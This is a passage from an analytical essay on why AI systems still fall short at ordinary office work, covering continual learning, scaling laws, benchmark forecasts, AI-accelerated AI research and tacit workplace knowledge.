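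Notes take less compute. Before the context window fills up, the model writes a summary, and the software running the model puts it at the start of the next session. But the summary may leave out something that turns out to matter, and tacit knowledge is the hardest kind to preserve this way. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements they had worked out together because the summary didn't include the reasons for them.

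With retrieval, the harness keeps the full records, searches them and adds the closest matches to the context window. The records would still contain the reason for Patel's improvement, word for word. But someone or something has to look for it, and a model has little reason to look for an explanation when a line of code merely looks inefficient. Brachman and Levesque raised the same objection to Cyc.

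Retraining changes the weights, so it could preserve skills that nobody has put into words. But it usually needs many examples, and a company that serves all its customers with one set of weights can't safely train one client's secrets into them. Retraining can also make a model lose old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton considers curable.

This happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities. Let *w* be the weights, *L*ₙ the error on the new material and *L*ₒ the error on everything the model could already do. One step of training replaces *w* with

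*w* − η∇*L*ₙ(*w*),

where ∇*L*ₙ is the direction in which the new error rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. *L*ₒ does not appear in this rule. To a first approximation, the step changes the old error by

−η ∇*L*ₒ(*w*) · ∇*L*ₙ(*w*).

If the two directions are similar, the product is positive and the old abilities improve too. If they are opposed, the model's error on the old abilities rises, and thousands of such steps can ruin an ability the developers didn't mean to change. For example, training a model on one manager's emails might make it worse at arithmetic.

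Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, but then they have to repeat old material every time. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, which Karpathy suggests doing for each user. He thinks people distil some of the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain during sleep, and language models have no such phase. He would like a model to review what happened, generate practice material from it, and train that user's extra weights on the material.

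Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that it isn't enough to put a user's data in the context window, and that ideally the model itself would change over time. He considers AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, among the best past work on the problem, but admits that games are much easier than the real world.

Karpathy criticises reinforcement learning for rewarding every step of a successful attempt, including any wrong turns. If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every step in those three more likely. A person would make far fewer attempts and then think about which parts had gone well. At work there is often only one attempt, and the only feedback may be a raised eyebrow.

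Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difference between human and model learning is one of degree. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he suggests that people also learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. If he is right, continual learning may arrive gradually rather than through a single breakthrough. Patel also expects early versions to be poor, and in December 2025 he estimated that human-level continual learning was five to ten years away.

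### Thinking that leaves no trace

Patel and Hassabis identify missing abilities, but they don't fully explain why those abilities lag behind the others. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) offers a general explanation. Training data mostly record what people wrote or did, and much of the thinking behind it leaves little trace. For example, someone who considers four restaurants and rejects three might send an email naming only the fourth, so a model trained on that email gets no information about how she chose.

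They call the poorly recorded functions cognitive dark matter, after the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. They list six areas:

- metacognition, which is monitoring and directing one's own thinking
- cognitive flexibility, or changing approach when the situation changes
- lifelong learning
- abductive reasoning, the leap from observations to a possibly new explanation
- social and common-sense reasoning
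- emotional intelligence

To illustrate, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page with three chess positions in which the player can give checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but none completed the task reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In further sessions, Claude Code didn't change its approach in response to feedback, even though it had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would check that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues say that newer models may well succeed, so the example illustrates their idea more than it supports it. They also argue, based on how success falls off on longer tasks, that the training after text prediction has recovered only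 some of the missing functions.

Their main evidence comes from the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which they sorted using a scheme that divides mental functions into three tiers. AI has largely mastered the first tier, which includes understanding language. It has made partial progress on the second, which includes planning and working memory. Researchers have rarely explored the third, which includes cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and understanding other minds. Nearly all the benchmarks tested only functions in the first two tiers. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer support.

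This finding is partly circular. If the third tier consists of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, they will rarely have tested them either. Mineault and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to sort the functions, and repeating the process fifty times shows whether the model was consistent but not whether it was right. Still, Burnell and colleagues started from a different list of abilities and also found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so developers probably do overlook these abilities.

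As a remedy, Mineault and colleagues propose training models on the process of thinking as well as its results. One source would be mathematical models of how people plan or judge each other, which researchers would fit to large experiments and then use to estimate the hidden steps behind people's choices. A second would be records of thinking in progress, such as eye movements or people talking through a problem aloud. A third would be recordings of brain activity paired with behaviour. Some studies have already improved audio and video models on language and social tasks by training them on brain activity. But the large sets of brain recordings mostly cover vision and language, where AI is already strong. Nobody yet knows how much data this kind of training would need, so Mineault and colleagues suggest first collecting about 500 hours of better-targeted data.

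It isn't clear that models need such data. By mid-2025, as Patel observed, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 could detect unproductive lines of reasoning and correct themselves. Reinforcement learning produced much of this ability by rewarding correct answers, without any recordings of mathematicians' brains.

Karpathy's explanation of jaggedness fits this better. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of his views in 2026, ability grows fastest where a program can check the result, because reinforcement learning needs verifiable rewards. A model can therefore be superb at code and still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they need to bring the car. Mineault and colleagues partly agree, since they say progress depends on good measures of success as well as rich data. But they would record more human thinking, whereas Karpathy's explanation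 suggests building better checkers. Recording human thinking may help more with emotional intelligence, because nobody has a good checker for it.

### Measuring ability by ability

If AI lacks a few specific abilities, a test that scores each ability separately should find very low scores next to high ones. Hendrycks and colleagues found this pattern with their scale. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for storing long-term memories. Two years of rapid progress raised most of the other scores but not this one, as Patel would expect. The zero depends partly on the researchers' decision not to count long context windows as long-term memory.

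The total is harder to interpret. A system with full marks for nine of the ten abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90% but might be a poor choice for a job that takes months to learn.

Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by not adding up the scores. They propose giving AI systems and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people each system beats on each of ten faculties. They want the tasks kept private, so that a model can't have seen the answers, and they want outsiders to check the tasks and the results. A system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. So far they have published profiles only of imaginary systems. They also warn that these tests don't replace trying a system on the actual job.

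Neither list includes consistency, the third item on Hassabis's list. Consistency is less an ability than how dependably a system uses its abilities, and an average score can hide differences in it. Suppose two assistants each complete eight tasks out of ten. If one always fails at the same two, their manager can do those herself, but if the other fails at a different two each day, she has to check everything. Burnell and colleagues do ask evaluators to report such variation.

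Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. Like inconsistency, poor generalization would affect every ability on a profile, and it would be harder to fix by adding a component.

### Whether notes and retrieval may be enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is needed for most of what AI could do. He told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that broad training, combined with learning inside the context window, might be enough. He described learning in the window as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job, but a person would still need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He considered longer windows an engineering problem, and thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning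 within a year or two anyway.

Amodei's best example is programming. He said users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can take minutes to read a codebase that a new employee might need six months to understand. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is itself a record of the work, and few other jobs have such a record. For video editing, Amodei suggested that an AI could study earlier interviews, the edit history and audience comments, and ask the staff questions.

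Their underlying disagreement is about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is in the records. Past edits show what an editor cut, but often not why. An AI that can ask her will recover some of the reasons, but probably not the ones she can't put into words. Amodei's argument is therefore strong for programming and less convincing for jobs that depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

Greenblatt raises a different problem for Patel. In mid-2025, agents working alone on software couldn't match people who had only three hours for the task. Nobody learns much about a firm in three hours, so a lack of learning on the job can't explain that failure. The same applies to the school pick-up in ShellBench, since a temp could read about it on her first morning and make sure somebody collected the child. An agent may need lasting memory to become a valued colleague after a year, but something else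 is causing many of today's failures.

### Whether human faculties are the right units

Even a reliable profile might measure the wrong things. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human thought are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. They reduce the problem by scoring what a system achieves rather than how, but their ten headings still come from research on people.

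Karpathy told Patel that developers are building "ghosts" rather than animals. Evolution shaped animals, whereas language models start by imitating what people have put on the internet. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the two kinds of mind to be made up of the same abilities. A machine that can reread all of a firm's files every morning may need less long-term memory than a person.

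Machines may also have weaknesses that people mostly don't. When Karpathy was writing nanochat, a small system similar to ChatGPT, he used his own routine to synchronize eight processors. The coding models kept suggesting the standard one instead, which he attributes to the conventional code in their training data. He suspects that models rely too much on what they remember and might cope better with unfamiliar situations if they knew less. A list of human faculties would probably miss this weakness, because more memory counts as an improvement on such a list.

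The list of missing abilities has also kept changing. Patel says that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. He predicts significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but expects that he will then be saying AI still lacks "X, Y, and Z". If he is right, Hassabis's estimate of one or two more breakthroughs is probably too low.

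## The view that current methods will close the gap

Others in the industry expect larger models, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses to be enough to close the gap. They think an assistant that books a table at a closed restaurant mostly needs more of the same kind of training. Most of them, including Amodei, do not claim to be certain.

"Current methods" is a loose phrase. In 2020, scaling mostly meant training a bigger network on more text. By the end of 2024, developers were also putting a lot of computing power into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Supporters of the view can treat this as an extension of the same methods, though critics can call it a new idea.

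### What scale buys

The case for larger models starts from a regularity. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and found that the average error per token, *L*, closely followed

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ.

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The estimated values of α and β are about 0.34 and 0.28. Doubling the number of weights therefore cuts the second term by about a fifth, and halving that term takes nearly eight times as many weights. Companies will spend billions on this kind of progress because it is predictable. But the formula only predicts average error, and nobody can use it to work out when a model will stop making a specific mistake,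 such as sending clients to locked doors.

Supporters of this view need a reason to think that current methods will overcome each of the four obstacles. On common sense, they argue that a model needs it to predict text well. Take the sentence "The restaurant was shut, so we ate at home." A model that doesn't connect the restaurant being shut with eating elsewhere might give "home" a probability of 0.1, for an error of 2.3, while one that does might give it 0.5, for an error of 0.7. The same knowledge reduces the error on many other sentences, so training favours it.

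This is also a reply to Davis and Marcus's long-tail argument. Hardly any text mentions a cockroach in a wine glass, but plenty mentions dirty cups, spoiled food and disgusted guests. A network that has learned what these have in common has most of what it needs to understand the cockroach case. Language models have learned to pass the Winograd test of pronouns, though Brachman and Levesque would answer that having knowledge is different from using it at the right moment.

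Longer context windows and tools are supposed to supply knowledge of the particular situation. An agent can search five years of email for past client dinners. Reinforcement learning can teach it to search before booking a dinner, because attempts that begin with a search will succeed more often. If the answer isn't in any file, the agent has to learn to ask someone.

On this view, agents will learn to improvise if developers train them on a wide enough variety of tasks. If an agent trains on a thousand kinds of task, a trick that works only in Excel earns reward in one of them, while reading the error message before trying again earns reward in nearly all of them. Training should therefore strengthen general habits most. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei compared this with text prediction. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow collection of books, generalized poorly, but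 GPT-2, which it trained on millions of web pages, began to manage tasks that nobody had trained it for. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as the range of tasks widens.

If he is right, developers can answer the objection Patel raised on the Dwarkesh Podcast site to drilling models in the use of web browsers and spreadsheets. The drills could be worth paying for if they teach a model to handle unfamiliar tasks too. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, have risen steeply this year, which is some evidence that they do.

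Supporters of this view expect a single network to integrate different abilities. The same model reads the email, picks the restaurant and writes the invitation within one context window, so engineers don't have to connect separate modules. Developers can also reward the whole job. If the agent books a good substitute but invites the client to the closed restaurant, it gets no reward, so training favours the attempts in which it checked the address. Karpathy's complaint about rewarding whole attempts is stronger here, though, because a long task may have hundreds of steps.

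The arguments about improvisation and integration both depend on reliable checkers, which do not yet exist for much ordinary work. Supporters have to hope either that better automatic graders will be able to assess such work or that habits learned on checkable tasks will carry over to it.

### The record of predictions

The other main argument for this view is that AI systems have repeatedly gained abilities soon after people thought those abilities were far off. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

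Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark from original problems by professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best system scored about 5% when Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish the best systems.

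The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems, down from 50. The corrections can't explain much of the rise, because even if two-fifths of the original answers had been wrong, a perfect system would have scored nearly 60%.

AI systems often master tests soon after doing poorly on them. Anthropic describes a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the maximum fifteen months later. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of AI, finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now do so for only months.

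Optimists' predictions have failed too, sometimes badly. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In August 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still thought developers could build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026. Amodei had described such AI as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. Astra may be close to that level in mathematics, but in November it failed at more than a third of ShellBench's office tasks.

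People are bad at predicting AI, and their recent errors about mathematics have mostly been underestimates. It is harder to infer that similar progress in ordinary work will soon follow. A FrontierMath problem contains everything the solver needs, and a program can check the answer, which makes it nearly ideal for reinforcement learning. Booking the client dinner has neither advantage. Test makers also tend to choose tasks they can score easily, so the tests on which AI quickly does well are probably a biased sample of what people do at work.

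In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Wiblin counts the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure this gap are odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. AI scores lower on messier tests, but the rise in scores on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks suggests that these scores can improve.

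Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids relying on any one test. It combines scores from many of them by assuming, roughly, that model *m*'s score on test *b* is

σ(*a*ᵦ(*C*ₘ − *D*ᵦ)),

where *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*ᵦ is the test's difficulty and *a*ᵦ is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. (The subscript β stands for the test.) The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. It can therefore compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them, and the scale doesn't run out when one test is saturated.

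On this scale GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. From GPT-5 to Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, close to the trend since 2024, so there is no sign of a slowdown. But if most of the tests in the index supply the relevant facts and have answers that are easy to mark, a model can score higher without getting much better at the associate's job in GDPx.

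A steady trend can also end abruptly. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), Raffel retells a story about aircraft from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. By 1965, planes had been getting faster and larger for so long that people speculated about commercial space travel. Boeing was then developing the 747 as something of a sideline to its planned supersonic airliner. Airliners today fly no faster than the 747 did. Faster ones were physically possible, but few passengers would pay for them. The comparison with AI is loose, because demand for a more reliable assistant is unlikely to disappear soon, but it is a reason not to treat a steady trend as an explanation.

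### AI that speeds up AI research

Some supporters expect progress to accelerate because AI will do more of the work of improving AI. These systems might discover the world model that LeCun wants or the learning rule that Sutton wants. Current methods could then close the gap indirectly, even if they can't close it on their own.

The most detailed figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The company rates its research and development tasks on a scale by Epoch that runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Its model Claude collaborates on a task if it does large chunks under close direction, and leads a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less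 than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated this from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to make the ratings. Those models might overstate how much Claude did. If they overstated it by about the same amount throughout, the rise from February to August is more reliable than the 26% figure.

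Leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean that research goes much faster. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s* makes the whole job

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. If the 26% now took no time at all, and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Speeding up 90% of it threefold would make it 2.5 times as fast. The slow parts soon matter most, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

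Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

An outside assessment in November went further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no clear bottleneck that would stop it going further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

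The two findings are compatible. Anthropic compared research with and without AI, while METR compared the recent pace with an earlier one. Other things, such as more computing power, can also raise the pace. METR also saw newer models. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only when models that Anthropic hasn't released are included, which may be why the public index still looks steady.

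Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for example, more computing power. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

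Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

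A doubling is substantial, and it is fairly strong evidence against the view that AI would be no help with serious research. It is weaker evidence about office work, because AI research is mostly software and experiments, with good records and measurable results, and current methods should do best at that kind of work. Introducing a small pilot survey of experts and superforecasters, METR (2025) noted that people disagree even about whether automated AI research would transform the economy.

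### How opinion divides

The survey that critics of scaling cite most is in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, two-thirds of them from people mainly in academia and about a fifth from students. The Decoder reports that 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and only 55% chose reasoning and 31% robots and other embodied AI. The 76% is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people, and of those most interested in AGI. The answer "unlikely" also covers very different views, since LeCun would give it, but so could someone who thinks current systems need only one modest addition.

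The survey also asked how much of a system would have to use symbolic AI, meaning explicit logic and rules, to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of respondents said at least half. That result also looks worse in hindsight. Four months after the report came out, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a formal solver. Mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but it is the kind where one would most expect to need explicit logic. The rise in FrontierMath scores also came after the report, so a repeat of the survey might well give a different answer.

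*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a Forecasting Research Institute panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before about 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

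These dates are for something much harder than matching an ordinary employee. A system could do most office work as well as the average person and still perform worse than the best tenth of lawyers. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which can lag behind what systems can do. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report after a critic showed that it had misread the answers to a question with this sort of indirect wording.

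The panel also predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Nearly all the progress the experts had expected by the end of the year arrived in under three weeks. That makes their longer-term forecasts look somewhat slow, though software is the field where AI improves fastest.

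The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model starts from *u*, the factor by which AI currently speeds up programming at such companies, and assumes that *u* − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses in their mid-2026 update were that *u* is 2, that *u* − 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to *u* = 20. The wait in months is then

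5 × log₂(19/(*u* − 1)),

or about 21 months.

The length of the wait depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4 in April 2026, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. A METR study of programmers measured only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because the people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the wait becomes about 33 months, and a longer doubling time would extend it further.

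The group also estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. Halstead allows for unknown obstacles and gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if developers go as fast as they technically can. After this update, METR found that the pace had doubled, which fits the faster forecasts better than the slower ones. But the Automated Coder milestone is about programming, where code can be run and tested, so the forecast could be right even if AI still needed help with work that is harder to check.

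## The view that the missing knowledge lies in workplaces, not in models

Some people think that even a far more capable model would fall short in ordinary work, because it can't know what nobody has recorded. Some of the knowledge a job requires is in one person's head, some is split among colleagues, and some doesn't exist until somebody does the work. The manager in the client dinner example may never have told anyone why she likes the usual place, so a more capable assistant wouldn't know either.

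### Unwritten and scattered knowledge

Michael Polanyi stated the main idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." People recognize a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. When the bicycle tips, the rider steers towards that side, and for a given tilt the sharpness of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at half the speed the turn has to be four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and memorizing it wouldn't help a beginner.

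In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's point to explain which jobs had resisted computers. For decades, a programmer could automate a task only by writing out every step, so somebody had to be able to state the steps. Autor argued that this is why computers took over so much bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, but made much less progress with cleaning and cooking, which take place in varied surroundings, or with management and law, which take judgement and persuasion. Cleaners and cooks are mostly badly paid and managers and lawyers mostly well paid, so employment grew at both ends of the pay scale while the middle shrank as a share of jobs.

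Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that people could easily state. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, he pointed out how much depends on particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is leaving half empty. A shipping agent could tell anyone about the half-empty ship, but there are far too many such facts, they change daily, and nobody knows in advance who will need them. Official statistics leave out these details because they lump unlike cases together. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what she needs to know about the rest of the economy.

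His argument is about planners at a distance, so it is strongest against the idea that one model could learn every firm's business during training. It is weaker against an assistant that reads the manager's email all day, because it is roughly in the position of the person on the spot. How close it gets depends on how much of the firm's business people settle by email rather than in person.

### The pace at which organisations change

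The best-known current version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a guide to their 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, they say they expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but slowly, even if its capabilities keep advancing fast. They therefore don't think a disappointing new model supports their view or that a breakthrough would count against it.

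Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Developers invent a method and build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives language models as an example of the first stage and an AI code editor as an example of the second. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the two argue that more capable models won't remove the limits on the later stages. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although better technology exists and the delay is very expensive.

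Missing knowledge causes some of the delay. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, highlights its claim that many organisations have never written down how they do things, and that firms keep other valuable knowledge as trade secrets. Some knowledge comes only from use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss an agent that books travel, which has to fail in real conditions before its developers can learn from the failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

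This view combines a claim that AI lacks knowledge with a claim that organisations are slow to change, and only the first describes a shortcoming of AI. If a hospital's lawyers won't let an AI system read patient records, the system will be useless there, but it might still be able to do the job if it could read them.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right as far as it goes. Electric motors couldn't read a factory's files or interview its foremen, whereas an AI system might be able to do both, and might then remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to a related argument about self-improving AI that many limits are external to the system, so better technical design can't overcome them. That is plausible for laws and air traffic control, but less so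 for missing knowledge, since finding things out is itself an ability that developers can improve.

### Why the code is the way it is

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) applies the argument to software. Shaw distinguishes tacit knowledge from implicit knowledge, which someone could in principle infer from other information. Training data contain only the "digital shadows" of both. She compares this with the old puzzle of an object that casts a square shadow from the front, a triangular one from the side and a round one from above. A solid block could cast these shadows, but so could a folding paper cup, and the shadows don't show that the cup is for drinking from.

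In software, the reasons for a design are often not recorded. Several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to work out a program's design from its code. Shaw reports that they largely recovered the parts and how they depend on each other, but largely failed to recover the ideas that led to that structure. She also cites a BBC report that Ford lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI and is now trying to rehire senior engineers.

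Years ago she visited a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The room gave the company less control than expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell or a change in a sound as they walked around. Once they sat in the control room, they missed these signs.

One of Shaw's cases, about forty years old, comes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Engineers told programmers that if a fault occurred, the computer running a chemical reactor should leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant the temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, it left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

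The programmers who lacked the engineers' knowledge in that case were human. Missing knowledge explains why any newcomer makes mistakes, but it doesn't by itself explain why an AI system should do worse than a human newcomer. Shaw calls the missing knowledge an inherent limitation of language models, because they can incorporate only what is in their training records. But a model in use can also take in new information, including the answer to a question. Either a programmer or an AI assistant would have avoided the accident by asking the engineers what they meant by "controlled variables".

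### Learning rules that nobody can state

The main counter-argument is that machine learning doesn't need anyone to state the rule. Face recognition, Polanyi's favourite example of tacit knowledge, is now a standard feature of phones. A programmer who can't explain how she recognizes her friends can still label photographs with their names. A network trained on those photographs can recognize the faces, though its rule may be as hard to put into words as hers.

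Autor discussed this possibility in 2014. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he described AI as nearly the opposite of older software, because AI is good at picking up tacit knowledge but less trustworthy with facts and rules. On this view, tacit knowledge is no barrier wherever there are enough examples. In the case of Polanyi's cyclist, a learning program could likewise find suitable steering movements by trial and error, without being told about the square of the speed.

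A network can learn an expert's skill from examples only if they contain what the expert responded to. No network could have learned the chemical operators' skill from the control room's data, because the instruments didn't record smells. The company could have put microphones and chemical sensors around the plant, recorded their output for a few years, and trained a network on what came before each fault. So the obstacle was partly the cost of recording, and whether that was worth paying depended on how often faults occurred.

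The best evidence that a firm can capture some tacit knowledge comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. The company gave its agents an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. The assistant's developers had taken a version of GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, labelled to show which had gone well and which came from the company's best agents. The assistant suggested replies, which the agents could ignore.

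Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. After two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The weaker agents also began to write more like the stronger ones. Agents who had used the assistant stayed faster during outages, when it gave them no suggestions.

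The developers extracted part of what the best agents did from their chats, without having to ask them to explain it, and this helped agents who hadn't worked it out for themselves. Some of the gain came from other sources, because the assistant also pointed agents to the company's technical documents and improved the English of those who were not native speakers. Customer support is close to an ideal case, with millions of similar conversations, a complete record of each one and a fairly clear result, whereas a manager might arrange only six client dinners a year. The study also doesn't show how the assistant would have done alone, because a person read every suggestion before it reached a customer.

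If AI can take over what beginners do but not what experienced staff know, firms should need fewer beginners. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, find a pattern like this in US survey data from early 2023 to mid-2026. They had language models rate how much time AI could save in each occupation, how much of the work it could finish alone, and how much people still do better, and averaged the three ratings into an exposure score out of 100. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12 points or so that an occupation's score rose, compared with similar occupations whose scores rose less. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations.

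This is only weak support for the importance of tacit knowledge. Most of the decline was among young people without degrees, in office and customer service jobs. The part of the score that covers what people do better includes physical presence, trust and legal authority as well as tacit judgement. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the changes.

### From single tasks to finished output

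If workplaces hold back AI, it should do much better on separate tasks than its effect on finished work suggests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) starts from this mismatch, noting that models had matched experts on GDPval by early 2026 while the economic effects of AI were still muted. The essay attributes the mismatch to researchers' need for tests they can run quickly and often, which limits the tests to clean tasks with a definite end.

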